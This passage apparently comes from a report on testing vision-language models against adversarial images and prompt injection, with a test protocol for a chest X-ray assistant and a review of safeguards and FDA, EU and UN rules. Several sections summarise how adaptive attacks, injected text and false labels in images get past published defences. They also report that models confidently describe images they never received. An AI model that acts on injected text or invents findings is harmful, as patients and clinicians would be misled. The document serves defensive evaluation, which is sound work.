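Judge models add errors. If an attack succeeds at rate $\alpha$, and the judge correctly identifies a share $t$ of the successes and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the failures, the expected published rate is $t\alpha + f(1-\alpha)$. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that both fail half the time and a judge that is 80% accurate on each. The published rates are 60% and 46% because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that judges that score well on ordinary outputs can become unreliable on outputs produced under attack, and that their accuracy depends on the combination of attack and model. People should therefore check a sample of the verdicts for each model and each attack.

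Some studies judge an attack's success by the attacked model's own score. Yang and Zhou (2026), in *Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?*, altered photographs so that CLIP-type encoders would match them to a chosen label, then tested whether an unrelated image classifier could detect the label's object. For comparison, they also tested the classifier on half-and-half blends with real pictures of the object. No attack was shown to reach the level of the blends, even with a perturbation size of 64/255, although the results for three were close enough to be inconclusive. In a comparison of three encoders, ordinary CLIP gave the highest scores to the images altered to fool it, but the outside classifier could detect the least of the object in those images. A high score on the attacked encoder is thus poor evidence that another model would make the same mistake. Deployers should score the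 final answer of the complete system they intend to use.

### Attacks that take the defence into account

Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to one of eight brightness levels before the model receives the image. A tiny change to a pixel usually doesn't change the rounded value, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and projected gradient descent has no direction to follow. As a result, accuracy under attack looks excellent. But an attacker who knows about the rounding can compute the gradient as if it were absent and push pixels across the nearest rounding boundary. Researchers call this effect obfuscated gradients, and Yang and Zhou say it led the field to distrust untested defences. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes a similar problem with adversarial training, where models trained on a fixed set of weak perturbations quickly failed against attackers who prepared new ones.

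Developers still publish defences without an adaptive test. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) prepares its attacks on undefended CLIP, then switches the defence on. It describes this as the standard setting and argues that real attackers know the public model but not the defence. That may be true for a while, but a defence that depends on secrecy loses its value once an employee, a supplier or a paper describes it.

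A result that looks too good can also be a warning. With *ATAC* (2025), a defence for CLIP, accuracy is sometimes higher on attacked images than on clean ones. An attack should make images harder to classify, so the defence may be recognising and reversing a trace left by this particular attack, which an adaptive attacker would try to avoid leaving. Testing at a single small attack budget can mislead as well. In *ReACT-CLIP* (2026), a competing defence called TTE had the best clean accuracy of all, but its accuracy under attack had fallen to single digits by a budget of 4/255.

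Adaptive attacks can also succeed far more often than fixed ones when the attack is text in an image. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) tested defences for two AI agents that operate websites. Against a defence called SnapGuard, a fixed attack compromised one agent 15.9% of the time and an adaptive attack 80.6%. On the other agent, the rate rose from 24.3% to 78.3%. Against most of the other defences, the fixed attack already succeeded at least 87% of the time, so an adaptive attack could add little.

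Text-only systems have done no better. *The Attacker Moves Second* describes a defence against which attacks reportedly succeeded 2% of the time on a fixed benchmark and 96% of the time under an adaptive search. According to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), Zhan and colleagues tested eight published defences against injected instructions and bypassed each one more than half the time.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested one defence that did hold, Progent, which works outside the language model. Progent cut the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2% under a standard attack, and an adaptive attack reached only 2.6%. The result fits the idea that safeguards outside the model are harder to manipulate. But an adaptive attacker can always use the standard attack instead, so a rate below 4.2% also means that the hand-made adaptive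 attack was not very good.

### What a clean result proves

If a system fails at rate $p$, the chance that it passes all of $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. For $p = 0.01$ and $n = 300$, that is 0.049. A tester who finds no failures in 300 trials can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. When there are no failures, this bound is roughly $3/n$, which gives 10% after 30 trials and 0.1% after 3,000. A single failure in 300 trials raises the bound from about 1% to about 1.6%.

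Trials are only independent if they come from different cases, so the 594 attacks on 18 patients in the oncology study would not count as 594 independent trials. The bound also applies only to the average failure rate across the whole test. If only 15 of the 300 X-rays show a collapsed lung and the model passes all 15, its failure rate on collapsed lungs could still be as high as 18%.

The bound also covers only inputs drawn in the same way as the test set, and an attacker doesn't draw inputs at random. Suppose random variations of an altered image succeed once in a thousand tries. A test of 300 variations would probably miss the weakness. Chen and colleagues limited their adaptive text attack to 1,600 attempts. An attacker who made that many independent attempts with the image would have about an 80% chance of succeeding at least once. A search that learns from each reply should do better.

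### Whether the model uses the image

*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models use the X-ray at all by keeping each question the same and swapping in another patient's X-ray. A correct answer should stay the same if the new X-ray has the same label for the finding in question, and change if it has the opposite label. An ideal model would score 0 and 100 in the last two columns below.

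| System | Accuracy on all questions (%) | Correct answers changed, same label (%) | Correct answers changed, opposite label (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 68.8 | 22.3 | 53.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.0 | 25.7 | 48.4 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 58.2 | 23.9 | 53.5 |
| MedGemma-27B-text (no image) | 55.3 | 0 | 0 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 47.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 46.6 | 13.6 | 15.0 |

LLaVA-Med answered "yes" to every question. Mistral changed its answers about as often when the label stayed the same as when it changed. Even the best three models kept about half of their originally correct answers when the X-ray contradicted them. A model given no image outscored two that had one, and it scored 91.8% on a block of questions where every finding was present. Two radiologists scored 86% and 82% on a balanced set of 200 cases, compared with 50% to 73% for the models.

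Lotfinia and colleagues also blacked out the region that a radiologist had marked. This changed between 17.5% and 33.5% of correct answers from the first three models in the table, more than masking an equal area elsewhere did. But it changed only 6.3% for a reference classifier whose sole input was the image. A model that keeps its answer without the marked region may be using other signs of the disease in the image, so the swap is the better test of whether it uses the image at all.

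Commercial models also answer questions about images they never received. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) put 200 such questions to models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models confidently described the absent image more than 60% of the time. When asked for diagnoses from absent medical images, Gemini 3 Pro reported diseases such as melanoma more often than normal findings. A failed upload could therefore produce an alarming report instead of an error message.

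Asadi and colleagues then trained a small text-only model on ReXVQA, a large set of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On questions it had not seen in training, it beat every multimodal model in the comparison and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average, so a model can evidently work out many of the answers from the text alone.

They also found that four commercial models kept on average 70% to 80% of their accuracy across six benchmarks when the images were removed. That figure should be read with care because some of the remaining accuracy comes from guessing. On yes-or-no questions, a model that scores 70% with images and 50% by guessing without them keeps 71% of its accuracy. GPT-5.1 usually did worse when it was told that the image was missing and asked to guess, so testers should remove the image and leave the product's ordinary prompt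 unchanged.

Offering an "unknown" option is not enough, because models often don't choose it when the image can't support an answer. In *Seeing without Looking* (2026), none of five open models ever chose it when there was no image. Under heavy noise, two chose it about 80% of the time and the other three almost never did. When the researchers replaced the object they were asking about with a different one, six models still said the original was there in 27% to 63% of cases. *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), from Microsoft Research, stress-tested six flagship models and found that newer models can be as brittle as older ones, or more so, despite higher scores.

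*Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) adds further controls, including blank images, scrambled patches, and similar-looking scans with a different correct answer. For free-text reports, *Visually Irrelevant Hallucinations in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a method that disrupts the image region each phrase seems to refer to and asks the model again. If the model still reports "opacity in the left lung" after the left lung has been removed from the image, the phrase probably did not come from the image. The method needs no reference report, but the program that locates the region can make mistakes.

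### Rare anatomy

A model may also rely on what is usually true of patients instead of what the image shows. Mayer and colleagues collected 100 images of rare anatomy, such as a sixth finger or two kidneys fused into one, paired them with 100 typical images, and asked the same simple questions about both. Average accuracy across 25 models fell from 71% on typical images to 28% on rare ones. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 79.9% to 43.9% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet's from 81.1% to 26.0%. The accuracy of three medical students fell only from 91.2% to 83.0%.

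In most of their errors, the models gave the answer that would be correct for normal anatomy. Shown a hand with extra fingers, they answered "five" 74% of the time, and for fused kidneys they answered "two" 96% of the time. They rarely chose "unsure" when it was an option. Longer reasoning made little difference, and a warning about rare anatomy improved most models' results by only 4 to 14 percentage points.

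A smaller experiment shows why a test needs both rare and typical cases. Mayer and colleagues asked three models what a doctor should do next, and the models did better on rare anatomy than on typical anatomy, even though they were no better at recognising it. They tended to choose the cautious option, which was correct for the rare cases and wrong for the typical ones. This tendency would have raised their scores on a test made up only of rare cases.

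The main questions were about counting and position, not diagnosis. The images were also public, so some models may have trained on them. The low scores are still a good reason to include unusual patients in any medical test.

### Objects and relations under attack

An overall score can also hide which ability an attack damages. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Relational Reasoning in LVLMs* (Banerjee and Saifuddin, 2026) compared questions about objects ("Are there any cherries?") with questions about relations ("Is the biscuit to the left of a banana?"). The white-box attack perturbed the image, within a limit of 4/255, to change the image encoder's output, and did not use the question. On everyday photographs, LLaVA-1.5 lost 15.7 percentage points on object questions and 21.4 on relational ones, while Gemma-4 lost 8.1 and 15.5. Random noise within the same limit had almost no effect.

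To check whether more cluttered pictures explained the larger loss on relational questions, Banerjee and Saifuddin took 637 photographs that each had equal numbers of both kinds of question. LLaVA still lost 5.55 points more on the relational ones (95% confidence interval 1.25 to 9.68).

The medical evidence is mixed on whether attacks reduce accuracy more for position than for presence. On ReXVQA, MedGemma lost 10.9 points on whether something was present and 14.1 on where it was. In one example, the attack made the model place a shadow at the base of the right lung instead of the left, an error that a reader could easily miss in a fluent report. But LLaVA and Gemma-4 lost more on presence than on position. Gemma-4 fell to about 17% on both, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the sizes of its losses mostly reflect its accuracy before the attack. These results support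 reporting presence and position separately, but they don't establish that position is always weaker.

### VSF-Med

A hospital might prefer a ready-made score, such as the one Sadanandan and Behzadan (2025) proposed for medical vision-language models in *VSF-Med*. Two judge models, GPT-4o-mini and a Claude model, rate each answer from 0 to 4 on eight dimensions, including prompt injection, misinformation and impact on medical decisions. A total of 0 to 4 out of 32 counts as low risk. The test set has over 30,000 altered questions and images based on chest X-rays.

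Adding the dimensions' ratings together can hide a severe failure. An answer with the worst possible rating for its impact on medical decisions and zero for everything else totals 4, which is "low" risk. The dimensions also overlap heavily, with correlations as high as 0.98 between some, so one failure can count several times.

The judges' reliability is unclear. Sadanandan and Behzadan report correlations between the two judges above 0.82 on every dimension, but their results section gives a range of 0.22 to 0.76, along with average disagreements of up to 6.32 points, which is impossible on a scale from 0 to 4. VSF-Med alters images with noise, checkerboards, arrows, interference patterns and hidden data. None of these changes uses the target model's gradients, so a good score would be weak evidence of resistance to the attacks in earlier sections. VSF-Med is more useful as a checklist of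 things to test than as a score for deciding what to buy.

### A protocol for a chest X-ray assistant

Suppose a hospital wants an assistant that drafts chest X-ray reports and marks each X-ray as urgent or routine. Radiologists read the routine ones the next day. The decision is whether an X-ray can wait, and the important features are a collapsed lung and a feeding tube in the airway. The attacker can alter X-rays that arrive from outside clinics, knows the defences and can query the same commercial model, but does not have its weights. The test could run as follows.

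1. Collect 300 X-rays of each dangerous finding and 300 with neither, one per patient, from the hospital's own machines. Keep them private. Add a smaller set of unusual patients, such as people whose heart is on the right. Two radiologists agree on each correct answer.
2. Run the complete system, with its real prompt, resizing and filters, on every unaltered X-ray twice. The second run measures how much the answers vary without an attack.
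3. Remove the image, then replace it with a blank one, then with another patient's X-ray with the same or the opposite finding. A confident report on a missing image is a failure, even if it happens to be right.
4. Add random noise of the same strength as the planned attack, as a control.
5. Attack with pixel changes prepared on several public encoders, at 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255, and with false labels in both plain and faint text. On 50 of the X-rays, let the testers adapt to every filter and prompt, with up to 1,000 tries each. Publish the rates for one try and for 1,000 separately.
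6. Sort the errors. A dangerous X-ray marked routine is the worst, and a harmless one marked urgent costs time. A finding on the wrong side needs its own count, as does a report so strange that any radiologist would reject it. People check a sample of any judge model's verdicts.

The hospital should set the pass marks before it sees any results. For each finding, it might allow the assistant to mark at most one of the 300 unaltered dangerous X-rays as routine, which would put the failure rate below about 1.6%. The hospital can't set a similar bound for the adaptive attack, because a better search could succeed even if 50 fail. If the adaptive attack succeeds, the hospital could still let the assistant draft reports but should not let it decide which X-rays wait.

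The test results apply to only one version of the system, so the hospital has to repeat the test after every model update and after any change to the prompt, resizing or filters. For steps 2 to 4, it can reuse the same X-rays and compare the answers case by case, which reveals changes that don't show up in the averages. Suppose an update turns 15 right answers wrong and 3 wrong answers right among the 900 main X-rays. Accuracy falls by only 1.3 percentage points, but chance alone would produce a split this uneven less than 1% of the time.

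The attacks in step 5 need to be prepared again each time the model is updated. An image tuned to the old version may fail on the new one even if the new one is no safer, so reusing old attack images would make almost any update look like an improvement.

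## Deployment safeguards and legal requirements

A model that fails an adaptive test may still be safe enough for some jobs if its operator, such as a hospital or a fleet company, can block the attack before it reaches the model or limit the consequences of a wrong answer. Most of the available measures come from ordinary computer security, where strong evidence supports several of them, but few researchers have tested them with vision-language models.

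### Verified images

Many attacks on medical models depend on someone changing the file between the scanner and the model. A digital signature makes such changes detectable. The scanner computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the data, and signs it with a secret key $k$:

$$s = \mathrm{Sign}_k\bigl(H(x \,\|\, \text{patient} \,\|\, \text{time})\bigr).$$

Here $H$ is the hash function, $x$ is the image, and $\|$ joins pieces of data. The receiving software recomputes the hash and checks it against $s$ with a matching public key. Changing even one pixel by one brightness level changes the hash, so the check fails. Including the patient and the time stops an attacker from substituting another person's genuine scan. DICOM, the standard format for medical images, already supports digital signatures.

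A cryptographic signature works regardless of how faint the perturbation is or how well it fools the model. It would stop MedFocusLeak, a false label added to a stored scan, and a fake X-ray convincing enough to also deceive a radiologist. The cryptography is well established, but the attack studies did not include signatures, so it is an assumption that they would work smoothly in a busy hospital.

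Legitimate changes to an image also break its signature. If one program compresses a scan and another resizes it, each has to verify what it receives and sign what it passes on, and an attacker who controls either program can sign an altered image. A simpler design is to check the scanner's signature on the server that runs the model, then do all the processing there. This would also detect changes made by a malicious browser extension on a clinician's computer.

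A valid signature shows where a file came from, but the picture may still mislead. FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) likewise notes that cryptographic authentication verifies the integrity of data but not its validity. A fraudster who photographs another person's mole with a registered camera gets a valid signature, and a car's camera would sign a faithful picture of a malicious poster. X-rays from outside clinics may arrive with no signature. A hospital could still use the model on these X-rays, but should not let it alone decide that they can wait.

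### Untrusted text

An operator can delete a file's metadata before the model receives it. This takes little effort and would have stopped the version of the skin attack that put the false diagnosis in the metadata. Masking text in the picture is harder. A text-recognition program may miss faint letters that the model can read, and the mask may cover part of a lesion or the "L" that marks the patient's left side. A driving system cannot mask road signs because it needs the information on them.

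Another option is to limit what text in a scan can make the system do. The component that reads the scan could return only "nodule", "no nodule" or "cannot tell", with no access to email, patient records or other software. This would protect well against commands, such as an order to send out a patient's file, but hardly at all against false evidence, such as a label that changes the answer from "nodule" to "no nodule". The best experimental support comes from Progent, the defence outside the model that held up under an adaptive attack, but that test involved software agents rather than scans.

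To catch false labels in an image, the operator could run the model twice, once with all detected text masked, and send the case to a person if the answers differ. This should catch the word "benign" beside a melanoma if the text detector finds it, but the idea is based on reasoning, not experimental evidence.

### A second reading and referral

A second system helps most if the attack rarely fools it. Suppose an attack makes each of two systems miss a tumour 60% of the time. If they fail independently, both miss it 36% of the time, but if they share an image encoder, they could both miss it as much as 60% of the time. If the attack fools the second system only 5% of the time, both will miss the tumour at most 5% of the time, however closely their errors are linked.

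The experiments give good reason not to use one vision-language model to check another. Adding a copy of the same model as a supervisor did not protect against injected text, and one false word caused models from three companies to fail. A conventional program that only detects and locates nodules was never trained to read, so a false label should affect it much less, although it may be vulnerable to pixel attacks aimed at it. In a car, lidar could provide a similar check. The evidence that different kinds of systems protect each other against these attacks is mostly indirect.

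The operator also has to decide what happens when the two systems disagree. If a person checks every scan that either system flags, an attacker has to fool both systems to hide a tumour but only one to cause a false alarm. The rule also adds work when nobody is attacking. If each system wrongly flags 10% of healthy scans, and their errors are independent, staff have to check 19% of healthy scans. That may be acceptable in cancer screening, but a car that braked whenever either system detected an obstacle could cause collisions on a motorway.

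Other reasons to refer a case include a missing signature and unexpected text. The model's confidence should not be the main reason, because the models in the skin study were at least as confident when a false label had misled them. An attacker could also trigger referrals on purpose. If a department normally refers 25 of its 500 daily scans, altering another 100 would raise the number its staff have to check from 25 to 125. In a moving car, nobody can review a case in time, so the system has to slow or stop the car, which carries its own risks.

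### Queries and downloaded weights

The query attack on MedGemma relied on token scores, which deployers can withhold. Limiting queries slows attackers who see only the model's answers. The adaptive text attack by Chen and colleagues used up to 1,600 attempts per task, and the patches for driving models took about 6,000 queries each. At 100 queries a day, the text attack would take up to 16 days per task and each patch about 60 days.

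An attacker could get around a limit on submissions per account by opening several accounts, and a hospital that sends 500 scans a day needs a high limit. A limit on nearly identical images would interfere less with normal work. Neither limit stops a transfer attack, which may need only one submission, or an attacker who has a copy of an open model.

An operator who downloads a model can compare the file's hash with the one its publisher lists. This detects a swapped file, such as a backdoored copy of a public encoder, but not an original that the publisher trained on poisoned data, because that file's hash still matches.

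An operator who uses a commercial model through an online service has no model file to check, and the vendor may change the model without notice. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain FDA clearance, says in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) that it has proposed running the same test every night to catch such changes. This should reveal a broad change in behaviour, but it would miss a backdoor whose trigger does not appear in the test.

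### Logs and an off switch

A hospital can investigate tampering only if it kept the evidence. For each case, it should store the image both as it arrived and exactly as the model received it, along with the prompt, the model version, the answer and what the clinician did next. At 20 megabytes per image, 500 X-rays a day come to about 3.7 terabytes a year, which a hospital can afford. The FDA recommends storing security logs outside the device. An attacker who controlled the device could otherwise erase them.

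Once someone notices an attack, an off switch limits how many people it can harm. The switch is of little use without a fallback, such as enough radiologists to read the queue without the model. In a review of medical AI in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that systems that carry out several steps on their own need error recovery and a way to bring in a human. Attackers could also target the switch itself, since forcing a shutdown on a busy day could delay care without altering any images. Hospitals should therefore control who can use it and practise working without the model.

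### FDA guidance

US law requires makers of connected medical devices to provide reasonable assurance of cybersecurity. FDA guidance recommends ways to do this but is not binding.

The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, is the guidance most relevant to adversarial examples. It lists the risks of data poisoning, backdoors and "model evasion", meaning inputs that attackers craft or modify to deceive a model. The FDA asks manufacturers to explain why their security testing suits these risks, and to include at least fuzz and penetration testing.

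Fuzz testing feeds malformed data to a program to see whether it breaks. An adversarial X-ray is a valid file, so a device could pass a fuzz test and still fail against every published image attack. In penetration testing, experts try to break into the device. They could use adversarial images, but the draft does not call for this.

In the draft, the FDA suggests that manufacturers consider defending against evasion with adversarial training and strict checks that inputs fit expected patterns. Such a check might reject a street photograph submitted as an X-ray, but would probably accept an X-ray with faint noise. The FDA also wants manufacturers that use adversarial training to explain how they manage the trade-off between robustness and accuracy, which is sensible because some robust encoders lose considerable accuracy on unusual images. The draft doesn't specify a perturbation budget to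 test or a maximum attack success rate for devices.

Finalising this draft is one of the FDA's top priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026).

The FDA's current cybersecurity guidance, dated February 2026, covers signed software updates, integrity checks and logging. Its recommended tests include malformed inputs, known vulnerabilities and penetration testing, but not adversarial images. It also recommends that manufacturers document how their devices would resist or respond to an attack that could harm several patients at once, a recommendation that suits a shared model well.

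The FDA addressed generative AI, including models that write reports, in an August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper sets no policy and no expectations for evidence. According to a summary by Innolitics, it proposes ten elements for testing such devices. One covers adversarial prompts and prompt injection, and counts needless refusals as failures. Another covers repeated runs and rewording. None of the ten elements, as summarised, concerns altered pixels.

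The paper would have manufacturers test the finished device rather than the underlying model, which law firm Covington highlights in Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). This matters for security because ordinary medical fine-tuning can make a model much easier to attack, as the SafeMed-R1 experiments suggest. Covington warns that formal policy could be months or years away. By early November the agency had received hundreds of comments, Reuter (2026) reported in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

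### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act legally requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, tampering with pretrained components, and adversarial examples.

The article does not prescribe a particular attack to test or a score to reach. Under Article 9, providers must test their systems against metrics and thresholds that they define in advance to suit the system's purpose. A provider could therefore report a good result after testing only a weak attack, and a regulator would have to judge whether the test was appropriate. Technical standards may eventually make these requirements more precise.

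These duties do not apply yet because an amending regulation, the AI Omnibus, postponed them when it took effect on 27 July 2026. For the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as critical infrastructure, the start date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, including medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. Until then, a maker of report-drafting software must still meet the general information-security requirements of EU medical device law.

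The EU AI Act leaves cars to vehicle approval law, and only obliges the European Commission to take requirements such as Article 15 into account when it writes new vehicle rules.

The Act also requires human overseers to be able to stop a high-risk system and to be aware of automation bias. Organisations that use such systems must keep the automatic logs for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period. Six months is too short for a missed tumour discovered after a year, and a log without the image would not help much.

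### The NIST taxonomy and vehicle rules

The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes as AI 100-2, covers adversarial inputs in far more detail than any of these laws and guidance documents. It classifies attacks by the attacker's goal, knowledge and access, and discusses the limits of known defences. Compliance is voluntary, and the document sets no minimum score that a system must reach. A hospital can use it to list the attackers it is preparing for, or to ask a supplier which attacks the supplier has tested for.

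The main international security rule for vehicles is UN Regulation No. 155, which applies in the EU, Japan and elsewhere. It requires carmakers to assess cyber risks, test their security measures before approval, and monitor vehicles for attacks afterwards. It does not mention adversarial examples and was written mainly to stop intruders from tampering with a vehicle's software or communications. An adversarial poster on a bus shelter can mislead a car without any such tampering, while its electronics are working properly.

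UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, sets numerical requirements for ordinary driving, including when the car must avoid hitting a vehicle that cuts in ahead of it, but refers to Regulation No. 155 for cybersecurity. A similar requirement for attacks might specify how often a car may misread a crosswalk with a patch beside it that was optimised to fool its model. Regulators would have to keep updating the patch, or carmakers could train their models to resist only that one.

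UN bodies have also been working on a broader regulation for automated driving systems that would require manufacturers to present a structured, evidence-based argument that their system is safe. The United States does not apply the UN rules, and carmakers there certify their own vehicles against federal standards.

ISO/PAS 8800, a voluntary specification published in 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. Developers who follow it must define properties such as robustness and provide evidence that the system has them. The specification deals mainly with unintended failures, while a separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434, covers vehicle cybersecurity. A poster designed to mislead a vehicle's AI is partly a safety problem and partly a cybersecurity problem, so a carmaker that assigns the two to separate teams could easily overlook it.

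| Text | Names adversarial inputs? | Calls for a test? | Sets a threshold for attacks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA draft on AI-enabled devices | Yes, as model evasion | Recommends fuzz and penetration testing | No |
| FDA device cybersecurity guidance | Not among its recommended tests | Recommends general security tests | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Yes | Testing under Article 9, with no set attack | No; providers define their own |
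| NIST AI 100-2 | Yes, in detail | No | No |
| UN Regulation No. 155 | No | Requires tests of security measures | No |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | No | Through No. 155 | No; only for ordinary driving |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Mainly concerns unintended failures | Evidence that the developer selects | No |

A product can meet the current rules without being tested against adaptive attacks. A hospital that wants such a test will have to run it itself or require it in the purchase contract.

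### Staged reliance

Operators can also come to rely on a system gradually. Suppose a clinic lets an AI system issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, physicians review the decisions afterwards, and after that they check a weekly sample. The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

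Physician review is a reasonable way to measure ordinary errors. If physicians found no serious error among the first 100 patients, the true rate would probably be below 3%. If they found none among the first 500, it would probably be below 0.6%. These bounds assume that the reviewers recognise errors and that later patients resemble the earlier ones.

The final stage shows why the same scheme is weak against targeted attacks. Suppose the system issues 1,000 prescriptions a week and physicians check 50 at random. If 2% of all prescriptions contain a serious error, four weekly samples have about a 98% chance of including at least one. But if an attacker alters one patient's case, there is only a 5% chance that physicians check it. If an attacker altered ten cases over a year, there would be a 60% chance that physicians checked none of them. Even a physician who did check an altered case might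 not notice anything wrong.

Ordinary errors occur from the first patient onwards, but an attacker who knows the schedule can also wait until physicians stop approving each case. A clean record over the first 500 patients may mean that the system resists attacks, or that nobody has tried one.

In its discussion paper, the FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that sells services to device makers, strongly supports this change, which would save those companies money. It argues that a study before sale captures one version of a model at one moment, while monitoring catches failures that nobody could have predicted. This is a good argument for ordinary errors and gradual changes in performance, but a much weaker one for rare, deliberate attacks. Monitoring may never reveal those attacks,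 so adversarial testing before sale would still be necessary.

A staged rollout could include planted attacks. The FDA paper describes "shadow deployment", in which a device runs in a live clinic without affecting care, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). During that stage, testers could add altered scans at unpredictable times and count how many got past both the model and its safeguards. Airports similarly insert pictures of weapons into luggage X-rays to test their staff.

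### Three levels of reliance

The safeguards an operator needs depend on what happens after the model answers. The FDA's discussion paper divides activities into four steps, from information that does not direct the user to fully autonomous action, and weighs each against the consequences of an error. Three levels are enough for choosing safeguards.

| Level | Example | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
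| Advisory: a person decides first, and the model can only add findings | A second look at a CT scan after the radiologist's own reading | Checked weights, metadata removal, logs, off switch |
| Reviewed: the model proposes, and a person approves | A draft X-ray report | All of the above, plus signed images, text checks, a second system of a different kind, and referral when the two disagree |
| Autonomous: action follows without review | Sorting scans by urgency, or driving | All that the setting allows, plus limits on actions that do not depend on the model, adaptive testing and a rehearsed fallback |

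The maker's description of a product does not determine its level. Innolitics notes that, in the FDA's view, adding "talk to your doctor" to an answer does not make it less directive. When software sorts scans by urgency, the decision to make a patient wait is autonomous because nobody reviews it, even though a radiologist eventually reads every scan.

At the advisory level, most of the protection comes from having the radiologist record a finding before seeing the model's answer. If the radiologist has already recorded a tumour and the model cannot delete that record, a false all-clear changes nothing. The protection disappears if busy staff start reading the model's answer first. The hospital could prevent this by having the software hide the answer until the radiologist has entered a finding.

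A clinician's approval is a limited safeguard at the reviewed level, since physicians in the fetal ultrasound study accepted 70% of the software's misses. The table therefore adds a second system, which doesn't tend to defer to the first. Signed images also matter at this level because the reviewer may be looking at the same altered file as the model.

Some safeguards are unavailable at the autonomous level. Signatures cannot protect a car from a poster, so the car has to rely on other types of sensors and on fixed limits on what it may do. The short list of treatments in the acne example is such a limit, because even an attacker who fully controlled the system's choice could obtain only a topical treatment.

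A hospital could limit urgency sorting in a similar way by letting the model move an X-ray forward in the queue but never back. A false all-clear would then leave the patient in their usual place in the queue. An attacker could still delay other patients by creating many false alarms, so the hospital would also need to cap how many X-rays the model can move forward each day.
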